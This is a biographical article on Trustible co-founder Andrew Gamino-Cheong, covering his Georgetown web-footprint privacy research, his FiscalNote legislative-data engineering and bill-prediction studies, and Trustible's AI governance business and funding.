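# Andrew Gamino-Cheong: from FiscalNote engineering to co-founding Trustible

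## Education and undergraduate research on privacy

Andrew Gamino-Cheong is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Trustible, a company in Washington, DC, that sells software for AI governance. He graduated from Georgetown University in 2015 and earned a master's degree at the University of Maryland in 2020. He spent about seven and a half years at FiscalNote, which sells data on legislation and policy, and then started Trustible with Gerald Kierce. If he joined FiscalNote right after graduating, he would have stayed until about the end of 2022, so he probably earned the Maryland degree while working there. In autumn 2024, Georgetown's Massive Data Institute, a research centre for technology and policy, made him a non-resident affiliate for two years.

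The fullest account of Gamino-Cheong's career is a short biography in the Massive Data Institute's *MDI Non-Resident Affiliates*. BBB National Programs' speaker page, *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, describes his FiscalNote years in almost the same words. Both are probably based on a text that he or Trustible supplied, so they count as one source. His degrees are better documented because people at both universities wrote about them separately.

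### Basic terms

AI governance means the rules, roles, records and checks an organisation uses to choose AI systems and control their risks. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays, for instance, must decide who can approve the purchase, what testing to do first and who is responsible for mistakes. Much of this work starts with an AI inventory, which lists the organisation's AI systems, the models and vendors behind them, and each system's purpose.

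A system's purpose matters because the EU AI Act sets duties according to how risky the system's use is. A system that screens job applicants or decides on credit is a high-risk AI system and has heavier duties, which may not apply when the same underlying model drafts marketing copy. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency on finding, measuring and managing AI risks.

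Gamino-Cheong previously worked in legislative tracking, which involves collecting bills and regulations from many governments and alerting clients to those that affect them. FiscalNote's founders had worked in government and, according to the company, found that this information existed but was scattered and hard to interpret. The first step in solving this is data ingestion, which means automatically collecting documents from many sources and converting them into records in a common format.

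### Degrees

Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy announced Gamino-Cheong's affiliation in *Massive Data Institute welcomes first cohort of non-resident affiliates*, which lists his first degree as a B.S. in computer science and government, class of 2015. His interest in how governments work therefore predates his job at FiscalNote. The announcement also lists a master's in computer science from the University of Maryland, without a date. His adviser there was Philip Resnik, a professor of linguistics who works on the computer analysis of language, and *Philip Resnik's Advisees* lists him under 2020. Resnik had earlier supervised the doctorate of Vlad Eidelman, who joined FiscalNote as principal scientist and later became its chief technology officer. Gamino-Cheong may have come to study with Resnik through Eidelman, though this is a guess.

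His academic work appears under the name Andrew Hian-Cheong. Resnik lists the Hian-Cheong who finished in 2020 as a co-founder and chief technology officer, and the undergraduate of that name is described as "now at Fiscalnote" in a list of former project members at Georgetown University.

One publication came out of Gamino-Cheong's Maryland years. It is about topic models, programs that sort a large collection of texts into subjects and list related words for each. Developers had come to grade these lists with automatic coherence scores, which measure how often the words occur near one another in a reference collection. A good score should rank a list about museums and painting above one that mixes in "waffle" and "piglet". The lead author, Alexander Hoyle, explained in the University of Maryland's *Ph.D. Student Alexander Hoyle is Lead Author of Paper Examining the Effectiveness* (2021)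 that the scores do not always do this.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Hian-Cheong, Resnik and three colleagues tested automatic scores for topic models against human judgement. They ran one older model and two neural ones on *New York Times* articles and on Wikipedia, then had at least fifteen crowdworkers judge each topic in each of two tasks. Workers rated how well a topic's words belonged together in one task and picked out a planted word that did not belong in the other. A standard automatic score clearly favoured one of the neural models, but in the human results that model did better only on the planted words, while the older model did better on the ratings. About a fifth of the differences reported by even the best automatic scores did not appear in the human judgements. Obscure vocabulary was part of the cause, since workers knew the words in the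 favoured model's topics only 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the other two. Buyers who choose an AI system by its vendor's test scores face a similar problem, because the scores may not measure what they care about.

### The web-footprint research

Gamino-Cheong himself connects AI risk with earlier work he did as an undergraduate, when he joined a privacy project under Lisa Singh, then an associate professor of computer science at Georgetown and later director of the Massive Data Institute. Georgetown University's *Understanding Your WebFootprint* traces the project to a 2010 class in which Singh was discussing privacy on social networks. A student asked why privacy mattered, since she wanted all her information online so that friends could find her. A National Science Foundation grant to Singh and two colleagues, Micah Sherr and Grace Hui Yang, funded work on an answer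 from January 2013 to December 2016.

Singh's group asked what a stranger can infer about a person from public profiles alone. Privacy settings let users decide whether to show individual items, such as a birthday or a home town, but the group was interested in the risk of combining them. An employer's name on one site, a first name and a neighbourhood on another, and a joke about turning thirty on a third may each be harmless, but together they may be enough for fraud or stalking. The group called this combined information a web footprint.

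*Helping Users Understand Their Web Footprints* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2015), a two-page poster with ten authors, describes a method for building a person's web footprint the way a stalker might. The imagined stalker starts with a few known facts, such as a first and last name, and may consult only public sources. The program stores each piece of information about the target as a "belief", which is an attribute with a value (such as city: Boston) and a degree of confidence.

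1. It puts the known facts into the footprint, then searches each site for profiles that match them.
2. It reads the free text in those profiles and extracts facts from it. For this it uses phrase patterns learned from a large body of text, so that a line such as "proud Chicago teacher" could yield a city and an occupation. It adds these facts to the profile as if the user had filled in the boxes.
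3. It joins profiles across sites. The join is probabilistic: two profiles need not agree exactly for the program to treat them as probably the same person's. From the joined profiles it derives further candidate beliefs and adds to the footprint those whose confidence passes a set threshold.
4. It takes the candidates that fell short and checks them against population norms, which are regularities learned from many other people's profiles. If most users with a given graduation year are about the same age, the year says something about an age that the target has hidden. Beliefs that now pass a second threshold go in as well.
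5. It repeats the third and fourth steps, since each new fact may unlock others, and stops when a round adds nothing.

CPS-VO's *Assessing Online Information Exposure Using Web Footprints*, a description of the grant, explains that the joining step needs special methods because public sources are incomplete, follow no common format and describe the same thing at different levels of detail. For example, one site may give a city and another only a state. A program that matches only identical strings will miss most such links.

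For the test, Singh and colleagues collected about 520,000 public profiles: 264,266 from Google+, 112,764 from FourSquare, 73,439 from Twitter and 71,253 from LinkedIn. They used about.me, where people list their accounts on other sites, to confirm which profiles belonged to the same person. The population norms came from 100,000 Google+ profiles and 49,823 LinkedIn profiles. The reported scores are averages over people whom the group could identify on all four sites. There were at most 3,916 such people, because the group had only that many confirmed Twitter profiles.

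The baseline was exact matching, which accepts a new fact only when two sites give the same value and nothing contradicts it. The table gives the number of true facts in the footprint under each method.

| What the stranger knows at the start | Exact matching | Web-footprint method |
|---|---|---|
| First and last name | 2 | 6 |
| Name and gender | 3 | 7 |
| Name and location | 3 | 10 |
| Name and education | 4 | 11 |
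| Name and city | 4 | 27 |
| Name and relationship status | 4 | 13 |
| Name and birthday | 4 | 11 |
| Name and college | 4 | 6 |

These counts appear to include the facts the stranger started with, because exact matching usually added at most one attribute to them, according to the poster. If so, exact matching from a name alone found nothing new, since its two "facts" are the first and last names, while the web-footprint method found four new facts. Given a name and a city, the web-footprint method went from three facts to 27.

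That last figure needs some caution. It is twice the next highest, and the poster does not explain how "city" differs from "location". The poster's text also gives 27 as the result for name and relationship status, while its table gives 13. The general pattern is more reliable than this single number, since the new method beats exact matching in every row. An extra fact did not always help, however, as adding the college left the total at 6, the same as with the name alone.

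The group also measured what share of the footprint was accurate, giving important attributes more weight, because extra facts are of little use to a stalker if many are wrong. The share was 0.83 when the program started from a name, and 0.96 when it also had gender, city, location and education. Exact matching was more accurate but found much less. Inference within and across sites produced 77% of the beliefs. Text extraction and population norms supplied over 20%, many of which would have stayed hidden without the combined method.

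People who sign up for about.me want others to find them, and those with accounts on all four sites are unusually visible even among them. Someone with one sparse profile may give away far less, so the averages are a poor guide to web users in general. Singh and colleagues argue that their combination of techniques models a real adversary more accurately than ordinary record matching, but they compared it only with other software, not with actual stalkers, and did not measure whether the exposed facts led to any harm. The poster also does not give the confidence thresholds used in the test. Lower thresholds would let in more facts and more errors, so readers cannot tell how much the counts depend on that choice. The experiment does show that, for people who are easy to find, a program can start with facts most would give a new acquaintance and get well beyond the information repeated across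 their profiles.

A longer paper, *Public Information Exposure Detection* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2015), followed in August 2015. Hian-Cheong was again among its seven authors, and it was runner-up for best paper at ASONAM, a conference on social network analysis. By 2017 the project had moved on to recommending changes to people's profiles. *Assessing Online Information Exposure Using Web Footprints* (Singh, Sherr and Yang, 2017) described a way of altering a profile until it matched a "persona", a set of attributes shared by at least 30 people, so that the profile's owner would be harder to single out. In a test on 1,600 people, location most often had to change. Another undergraduate, Janet Zhu, had written her senior thesis on such recommendations.

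Hian-Cheong defended his thesis, *Building Web Footprints using Semantic Similarity*, in April 2015, according to the project's news page at Georgetown University. Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning rather than spelling. A program that compares meanings can treat "attorney" and "lawyer" as the same job and count the match as evidence that two profiles belong to one person, while a program that compares only letters would miss the match. The subject fits one aim of the grant, which was to reconcile the vocabularies of different sites. The thesis is the part of the project that is clearly his. The 2015 poster does not list which of its ten authors built which component, so its results belong to the group.

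Gamino-Cheong has said that much of how he now approaches the dangers of AI and other new technologies goes back to the privacy research he did under Singh as an undergraduate. The evidence for this influence is his own word, given nine years later in the McCourt School's announcement of his return to Georgetown, an occasion that invites generous remarks about former teachers. The claim is still plausible, because the project and AI governance both deal with the harm that systems can do to people by inferring things they never disclosed.

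## Engineering at FiscalNote: turning legislation into data

Tim Hwang, Gerald Yao and Jonathan Chen started FiscalNote in June 2013, according to the company, so it was probably about two years old when Gamino-Cheong joined. It sold subscriptions to a website for following legislation and regulation. A subscriber interested in the minimum wage, for example, could pull up pending bills in Congress and the state legislatures, according to a Princeton Alumni Weekly profile of Hwang. For each bill, the site estimated the chance of passage and sorted the relevant legislators into five groups, from likely yes to likely no.

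In 2018 FiscalNote had 1,300 clients, including Toyota and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. They paid from $10,000 to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Tim Hwang’s FiscalNote is revolutionizing Washington lobbying with big data* (2018). That summer FiscalNote bought CQ Roll Call, a publisher of political news, for $180 million, and it later had 5,000 clients.

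Gamino-Cheong's biography still gives FiscalNote's old New York Stock Exchange ticker. The NYSE (2026) suspended trading in the shares in March 2026 because their average price had stayed below $1 and the company could not use the usual remedy after a recent reverse split. The shares now trade over the counter. In August, FiscalNote (2026) forecast revenue of $74 to $76 million for the year.

### Why state legislation is hard to track

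State legislation is harder to track than that of Congress, a single legislature on which researchers have long had good data. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) reports that roughly 7,000 state legislators introduce over 100,000 pieces of legislation a year and enact more than 30% of them. Congress takes up over 10,000 in a session and enacts less than 5%. A business that operates nationwide therefore has far more state bills to watch than federal ones, and each state bill is more likely to become law.

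Each legislature also has its own website and its own names for the stages a bill goes through. In 2012, researchers wrote that keeping clean, complete databases across many legislatures "seems insurmountable". Developers at Open States, an open-source project that collects this data, have had similar trouble. *The Hellscape that is Scraping Legislative Data as an Open Source Project*, a summary of their Southern California Linux Expo talk, mentions government offices that vanished and a data source whose address they received on a napkin.

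### Gamino-Cheong's roles

In his 7.5 years at FiscalNote, Gamino-Cheong was a software engineer, tech lead and engineering director, according to his biography at BBB National Programs. The biography has no dates for these roles. A tech lead makes technical decisions for a team of programmers, usually while still writing code, and an engineering director generally manages several teams. His profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, calls him a machine learning engineer and tech lead who developed and deployed AI systems to analyse policy making.

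Trustible (2023) wrote in its launch announcement that its two founders "had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the policy landscape". For Gamino-Cheong, 7.5 years is the better figure, because FiscalNote was not quite ten years old at the time and he had been an undergraduate for its first two years.

According to his biography, he "helped" build data ingestion systems, search infrastructure and a collaborative machine learning platform. No source separates his work from his colleagues'. In 2018, FiscalNote's research and development team had 46 people, including a squad dedicated to data ingestion.

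### From a legislature's website to a client's alert

Suppose a Pennsylvania state senator introduces a bill that would make restaurants list allergens on their menus, and a restaurant chain subscribes to FiscalNote. *Systems and Methods for Predicting Future Event Outcomes Based on Data Analysis* (Eidelman, Grom and colleagues, 2017), a patent application by FiscalNote staff, describes many of the steps that follow. A patent application covers what a system may do, so the actual product could have differed in detail.

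The first step is data ingestion. A crawler, a program that follows links through a website, visits the legislature's site at set intervals and finds the new bill. It might visit one site every hour and a weaker one every two hours to avoid overloading it. A second program copies the page and any attached files and converts them to plain text. If the site blocks crawlers or the program cannot interpret a page, a person steps in.

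The software then picks out the bill's sponsors, its committee, the versions of its text and the dated list of actions on it. Because states describe the same stage differently, FiscalNote translated each local term into a common one, such as "introduced", "assigned to committee", "reported from committee" or "passed". The client sees the common term on the bill's timeline, even where the state does not officially use it. The restaurant chain can then ask for every allergen bill that has left committee, in any state, without learning each legislature's vocabulary. FiscalNote received a patent in this area, *Systems and methods for mapping to milestones in a policymaking process* (Simpson, Hok and colleagues, 2020).

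Gamino-Cheong's biography calls the ingestion systems "proprietary", but FiscalNote also collected data with a commercial web-extraction tool, as the vendor announced in *Import.io Provides Scalability and Data Quality to Help FiscalNote Increase Value* (2018).

Next, the client has to find the bill. A search system keeps an index of which words appear in which documents, so it does not have to reread a million bills for every query. The chain's analyst might save a search for "allergen" together with "restaurant" or "menu", and the system would run it on new bills as they arrive. In a pandemic-era job advert titled *Machine Learning Engineer*, FiscalNote listed Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, among its tools and sought people to improve the ranking of results.

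Keyword searches can miss bills that use different words, and broad searches return too many results. *Building a Better Policy Management Solution* (Stowe, 2025), a company post about PolicyNote, reports that FiscalNote's clients complained of spending too much time sifting through alerts. PolicyNote, the successor to the platform FiscalNote had when Gamino-Cheong worked there, also accepts questions in plain English.

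A machine learning platform is shared software for training, deploying and monitoring models. For the allergen bill, one model might estimate the chance of passage and another might recommend the bill to a client whose keywords missed it. FiscalNote's advert describes data scientists, data engineers and application engineers working together on the same core systems. Human corrections fed into retraining, and engineers watched for drift, the loss of accuracy when new data stops resembling the data a model learned from. Gamino-Cheong's biography does not explain the word "collaborative", but it probably refers to this kind of shared work.

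Finally, the bill appears in one of the chain's "Discovery Alerts", which are inboxes for newly matched legislation. The mobile app opens on a list of these inboxes and shows the number of new bills in each, according to help text in Comparably's *FiscalNote FAQs*.

In 2018, analysts at Southwest Airlines learned through FiscalNote of a meeting where Rhode Island's airport authority would argue for a tax on fuel bought at the state's largest airport. Southwest sent representatives, and the airlines and their trade association defeated the bill.

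### Predicting which bills reach the floor

The floor-action study by Eidelman and colleagues gives the clearest public view of what FiscalNote's models could do in those years. All three authors worked at FiscalNote, but Gamino-Cheong was not among them. They asked whether a model could predict, on the day a legislator introduced a bill, if the full chamber would ever consider it. Most bills die in committee, and on average only 41% reach the floor, ranging from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

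The data came from the legislatures' websites and covered about a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, DC, with around ten legislative sessions per state. A bill counted as a success if it passed its first chamber or had a recorded floor vote there. A bill that a committee approved but the chamber never took up counted as a failure.

The models used several kinds of information:

- **Sponsors:** their identities and parties, and a score from 0 to 10 for how far each legislator's past bills had got compared with those of colleagues.
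- **Committee and bill details:** which committee received the bill, whether its sponsors sat on that committee, when they introduced it and whether a companion bill existed.
- **Text:** the official title and description, which together averaged 35 words. The full bills averaged 11,000 words, and the models did not read them.

Because legislatures work differently from one another, Eidelman and colleagues trained four separate models for each of 100 chambers. Three were of different types, and the fourth combined their predictions. The baseline always predicted the more common outcome in each state.

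The table gives average results across the states. Log-loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to what happened. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

| Information used | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 0.60 |
| Text only | 73% | 0.53 |
| Sponsors only | 76% | 0.48 |
| Committee and bill details | 81% | 0.39 |
| Sponsors, committee and bill details | 85% | 0.32 |
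| All of these, with text | 86% | 0.31 |
| All of these, plus events after introduction | 94% | 0.16 |

Using everything known at introduction, the models were wrong 14% of the time, against 32% for the baseline. Judging by log loss, the typical probability given to the true outcome rose from about 55% to about 73%. Adding text to the other information improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. That might mean that a bill's backers and committee matter more than its subject, but 35 words are weak evidence of how much a bill's text can reveal.

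The important factors varied by state. The sponsor's majority-party membership was the top sponsor-related factor in Wisconsin, where parties are strong, but among the least useful in Texas, where they are weaker. Bipartisan sponsorship ranked in the top five in Missouri and Virginia but below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. A single national model could have obscured these differences.

The 94% in the last row is less impressive as a forecast because the model's inputs by then include amendments, votes and committee decisions up to the point of floor action. Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *FiscalNote* also gives a figure of 94%, repeated from 2016 press coverage, but for predicting whether a bill will become law. That would be a poor result for Congress, where predicting that every bill will fail would be right more than 95% of the time.

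Even the 86% may be too high for bills in a future session. Eidelman and colleagues split their data into ten parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other nine. This method usually mixes old and new bills, so the models may have learned from bills introduced after the ones they had to predict. Gamino-Cheong warned of this kind of gap when commenting on a 95% accuracy claim by the business-data company Crunchbase. He said it was common for a model to do well on past data and then perform "terribly on predicting new upcoming stuff".

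FiscalNote's researchers soon turned to the full text of bills. *BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019) introduced the first dataset for training models to summarise US bills, and showed that models trained on congressional bills could also summarise Californian ones. AI-written summaries are now a standard feature of PolicyNote.

### Who gets credit for the technology

Gamino-Cheong is not named, under either of his surnames, among the four inventors on FiscalNote's 2017 patent application or the six on the milestone patent. Trea's *FiscalNote, Inc*, a list of the company's patents and applications, does not name him either, but it gives only the first inventor of each, so he could still be a co-inventor on one. Security Magazine credits Vlad Eidelman, lead author on the floor-action study, with the first version of the patented technology.

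This does not contradict Gamino-Cheong's biographies, because patents name the people who thought of an invention, and many engineers build and run systems that others thought of. But it means the evidence for his part in the three systems comes only from those biographies.

### Who benefits from policy data

Hwang said FiscalNote helped small organisations by giving a local union the same information about lawmakers as a "mega-corporation". Its prices partly support this. Chris Lu, a former deputy labour secretary who had joined FiscalNote, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that nonprofits typically paid "in the low five figures" and large multinationals in the high six figures. Professional lobbyists could cost a small business $5,000 to $20,000 a month.

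Lorelei Kelly, who studied Congress at Georgetown's Beeck Center, objected in MIT Technology Review that taking part in democracy should cost nothing and that a service ordinary citizens cannot get is not democratic. Her objection is stronger for the analysis, which was FiscalNote's main selling point, than for basic facts about bills, because services such as LegiScan publish weekly datasets of bills and votes for every state. Gerald Kierce, then a product marketing manager at FiscalNote, said "Anyone can get data" and argued that the value lay in connecting it.

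Tim LaPira, a political scientist at James Madison University, worried instead that such tools mostly help groups that already have the staff to act on what they learn. He also argued that lobbying is mainly about preventing change, so better data would help obstruction more than it helped "the little guy". The Rhode Island fuel tax fits his account, since Southwest had people to send and its side blocked a bill. But it is one case, and neither LaPira nor Hwang offered figures on how small and large clients fared.

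Hwang replied that FiscalNote only supplied data and that clients decided how to use it. He also called it "a pretty substantial weapon to advance your agenda", which tends to support LaPira, because clients with the staff to use it would benefit more.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former US deputy chief technology officer, thought FiscalNote sounded "less like a robot lobbyist and more like a robot research intern", because working out what policymakers will do still takes human judgement. If he was right, comparing FiscalNote's price with a lobbyist's fees is misleading. A small group that subscribed would save on research but still need someone to make its case, while large companies already had people to do that.

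## Founding Trustible with Gerald Kierce

Gamino-Cheong started Trustible with Gerald Kierce, a colleague from the business side of FiscalNote. Kierce, the product marketing manager who had argued that FiscalNote's value lay in connecting data, rose to vice-president and general manager of its AI Solutions division. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Gerald Kierce*, a conference biography, also lists posts in customer success and corporate development, and a period as chief of staff, over nearly a decade at the company. He previously worked at the Corporate Executive Board, an advisory firm that is now part of Gartner. He has degrees in entrepreneurship and political science from the University of Dayton.

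Kierce became chief executive and Gamino-Cheong chief technology officer. In an interview for the RAI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), Kierce described his job as product development, customer engagement and market education. In CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), Gamino-Cheong said that he oversaw product development, so either their roles overlap there or the founders have since divided the work differently. Kierce speaks for the company on money and markets, and both of its funding announcements quote him but not Gamino-Cheong.

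### The launch in April 2023

Trustible operated in "stealth", or without publicity, until it announced itself in a press release on PR Newswire on 19 April 2023. The release gives no founding date. Gamino-Cheong's dates suggest that he left FiscalNote around the end of 2022, only a few months before the announcement.

Trustible had raised $1.6 million in a pre-seed round, the earliest stage of outside investment. Harlem Capital led the round and VamosVentures joined it. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Trustible on the deal, reports the same amount and lead investor. Tim Hwang and Gerald Yao, two of FiscalNote's co-founders, invested as individuals, as did Julius Genachowski, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Neal Parikh, a former director of AI for New York City.

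Trustible was working with pilot customers in technology, financial services and healthcare. The only customer it named was Citibeats, whose chief executive, Ivan Caballero, wanted to comply with the EU AI Act before it was required. The Act was still a bill that lawmakers could change, and it did not enter into force until August 2024. Caballero was preparing for it much as a FiscalNote client might prepare for a bill in committee.

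Trustible cited a survey by the consulting firm Accenture as evidence of a market. In the survey, 77% of enterprises called future AI regulation a company-wide priority, but only 6% had built the means to govern AI responsibly. More than 80% planned to spend at least 10% of their AI budgets on regulatory requirements by 2024. The survey shows that large companies expected regulation to cost them money, but it is weaker evidence that they would buy software, since they could also comply using their own lawyers and spreadsheets.

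### The founders' reasons

According to the release, after years of applying AI to policy, the founders were "now applying global policy to the AI space". The line is unsigned, so either founder or a publicist may have written it.

Both founders came from FiscalNote, where Gamino-Cheong had worked on systems that turn legislation into data and Kierce had dealt with the clients who bought that data. Trustible helps companies keep up with AI rules, which requires both kinds of experience. Hwang and Yao also invested their own money in Trustible, which suggests that they trusted their former employees and did not see the company as a rival. However, early investors often back people more than ideas, and the release does not give the size of Hwang and Yao's stakes.

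None of this shows why the founders left. They may have got the idea at FiscalNote, or only the skills and contacts to act on an idea many people had at the time. ChatGPT had come out less than five months before Trustible's launch, and Kierce cited "the advent of Generative AI" when explaining why trust in AI mattered.

Kierce has said more about why other organisations should govern AI than about why he started a company to help them. In 2024 he told the RAI Institute that governance is good business, that regulation will require it, and that it is the right thing to do. After speaking to hundreds of companies, he had concluded that most people meant well but lacked the tools to anticipate a biased or discriminatory system. Trustible's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation gives the moral argument some weight, because it commits the company to a social purpose as well as to profit.

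Gamino-Cheong does not appear to have published an account of why he left FiscalNote. The closest is a remark to the McCourt School of Public Policy, in which he credited his undergraduate privacy research with shaping how he thinks about risk. He could have learned to worry about AI at Georgetown and seen the business opportunity at FiscalNote.

### The 2025 seed round and the change of pitch

On 10 June 2025, Trustible (2025) announced a $4.6 million seed round, which brought the total from its two announced rounds to $6.2 million. Lookout Ventures, a firm that backs young business-software companies outside Silicon Valley, led the round. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a former chief information officer of Deloitte also invested. Wilson Sonsini (2025) again advised on the deal. Bedford (2025) reported in *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance*, an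 article for the county's economic development office, that the company planned to double its team in Arlington, Virginia.

The 2025 announcement names only three existing investors, all of them firms, and a later list of Trustible's backers ends with unnamed "angel investors". The absence of Hwang and Yao from the announcement is therefore not evidence that they broke with the company.

The two announcements differ more in what they emphasise. The table counts every reference to regulation and AI adoption, including in headlines and quotations from investors and customers.

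| | April 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $1.6 million | $4.6 million |
| Lead investor | Harlem Capital | Lookout Ventures |
| AI laws and standards named | EU AI Act, NIST AI Risk Management Framework | None |
| References to regulation | 8 | 3 |
| References to adopting AI | 1 | 10 |

Trustible's emphasis clearly moved from compliance towards faster adoption, but it had made both claims before 2025. In its 2023 release, it already offered to help organisations "confidently adopt AI technologies" and stand out from competitors. In its 2025 release, it still promised "safe and compliant" adoption and cited a Microsoft study in which 85% of senior executives felt unprepared for emerging AI regulations. Kierce's position in his 2024 interview was between the two, since he put the business case first and regulation second.

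Gamino-Cheong has explained how governance might speed AI adoption. He told CHAI that many organisations already have privacy and security protections but do not count them as safeguards against AI risks, so they spend longer than necessary reviewing each proposed use of AI. A customer that matches its existing protections to those risks may find that only two or three out of twenty risks still need work. It can then reuse that result for similar proposals.

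This is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. Trustible reported that one Fortune 500 consumer goods maker had doubled its number of AI uses since becoming a customer. Many large companies were adding AI quickly in those years, and the announcement includes no comparison with a similar company that did not use the software. Kierce had earlier cited a Gartner report in which 46% of organisations with AI governance frameworks had seen revenue rise and 30% had cut costs. Well-run companies may be more likely both to set up such frameworks and to grow, so these figures do not show that governance caused the gains.

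The customer figures in the 2025 announcement are also hard to interpret because Trustible did not give its total number of customers. It reported that 38% were in the Fortune 500, 62% were publicly traded and over 87% had global operations. Three, five and seven customers out of eight would produce almost exactly these percentages, as would 30, 50 and 70 out of 80.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

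A delay to the EU AI Act in July 2026 was a setback for the idea that regulation would bring in customers. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment.

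The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. The technical standards companies would need in order to comply were not ready on time, nor were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs more than was justified.

The delay may also reduce the number of systems that ever come under these duties. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 can now use this exemption, which it would have missed under the old timetable. The effect will depend on how often vendors redesign their products, and AI products tend to change quickly.

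For Trustible, the obvious danger is that customers put off buying. Kierce warned in 2024 that organisations that delayed risked paying more to add compliance later. In the EU, however, waiting gained organisations sixteen months, and those that had prepared for August 2026 spent the money earlier than they needed to.

Lawyers have cautioned companies against relaxing. An article in the National Law Review calls it a mistake to treat the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide says that preparing a high-risk system for its formal assessment takes several quarters, so a company aiming for December 2027 cannot wait until that autumn to start. The rules already in force remain, though the amendment softened one of them. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they must take measures to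 support that understanding.

This advice is sound for companies with high-risk systems, but they still have less reason to hurry than before. The amendment's new deadlines are unlikely to bring Trustible much business. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and few insurers or hospitals need governance software to comply with that ban.

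Trustible changed its pitch more than a year before the postponement, so the postponement cannot explain the change. The new pitch probably limited the harm to the company, since by 2026 it was no longer presenting itself mainly as a way to meet a European deadline. Neither funding announcement includes revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how many sales had depended on the EU AI Act.

### Demand without a deadline

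Trustible still sells to customers who care about regulation, though not necessarily AI laws. Kierce told CHAI, a health AI coalition whose members include large US health systems, that the company works mainly with healthcare, insurance and financial services. These industries had strict rules and cautious legal departments long before the EU AI Act. Kierce said Trustible came to CHAI because its customers kept asking about the coalition's frameworks, which suggests that some of them wanted help with industry guidance as well as the law.

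In a comment on Qwoted, Gamino-Cheong called the lack of universal AI policies "a major blocker" for risk-averse fields such as healthcare. On this view, the two pitches support each other, because a cautious hospital will use more AI once it knows what counts as acceptable. If he is right, a delay in the rules could slow customers' AI projects as well as their spending on compliance.

Insurance is another possible source of demand. In October 2025 Trustible and Armilla AI, an agency that specialises in AI insurance, announced a joint offer of governance software and AI liability cover for regulated industries (Trustible and Armilla AI, 2025). A company that fears being sued over a faulty system has a reason to document its checks whatever the EU decides, but the announcement does not show whether customers bought the offer.

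In June 2026, Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a comparison of leading vendors. Trustible (2026) announced that it had received an honorable mention, which Gartner gives to companies it considers notable but does not rate alongside the main vendors.

Trustible also has to compete with companies that have raised much more money. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a startup founded by Raj Rajamani, Jared Phipps and two others had raised $34 million in seed funding, more than five times the total of Trustible's two rounds. The startup's software flags AI systems that act outside their intended purpose and tracks what each one costs, which appeals to companies unsure whether their AI spending is paying off. Investors evidently expect demand for AI governance regardless of the EU's timetable.

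## Work as chief technology officer of Trustible

As chief technology officer, Gamino-Cheong oversees development of Trustible's AI governance platform. Kierce described it to CHAI as "TurboTax for AI governance", after the American program that guides people through their tax returns. Users answer questions about an AI system, and the software identifies which risks and rules probably apply.

According to the product description in Gartner's *Trustible Responsible AI Governance*, the platform is for governance staff, such as compliance officers and lawyers, rather than data scientists. Gartner lists the company as having 11 to 50 employees. In a company that small, the chief technology officer is probably closely involved with the product, but no source says which parts Gamino-Cheong designed.

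### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose an insurer with an office in Dublin wants to buy a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The functions described below come from Trustible's product descriptions and The CTO Club's *Trustible Review*. Commissions help fund The CTO Club's reviews, and this one is careless in places. For example, it describes Trustible's pricing as transparent in one place and as not transparent later.

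The head of recruitment first fills in an intake form with what the program does and who sells it. Trustible passes low-risk requests quickly and sends high-risk ones to a full review. The program then goes into the AI inventory, which has separate records for uses, models and vendors. The law firm Seyfarth's *Workplace AI* says a generally low-risk tool may become high-risk when an employer uses it to influence hiring, so a separate record for each use helps.

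Trustible then assesses each use, scoring it by its attributes, which here might include an effect on people's jobs and the handling of personal data. The software also uses AI to read the vendor's documents and point out gaps, such as missing test results for older applicants. Seyfarth advises employers to test vendors' descriptions for themselves. An employer remains responsible even if, as many vendors stress, a human makes the final decision.

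The software then matches the use to laws and standards. CV screening is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) notes exceptions. The insurer did not build the program, so it is probably a "deployer", which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* defines as any legal entity using an AI system professionally under its own authority. According to WageHourTools' *EU AI Act HR Compliance Checker*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and have people oversee it.

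Those duties now start in December 2027. A ban on AI that infers emotions in the workplace already applies, so the insurer would need to check at once whether the program has such a feature. Trustible covers more than ten legal and voluntary frameworks, including the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The insurer can document the program once and reuse the answers for each framework.

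Trustible also recommends mitigations, or measures that reduce a risk. To deal with bias, the insurer might compare how often the program shortlists men and women. To keep recruiters from relying too much on the ranking, it might have them read a sample of the rejected CVs. Existing protections, such as limits on who can see applicants' data, also count.

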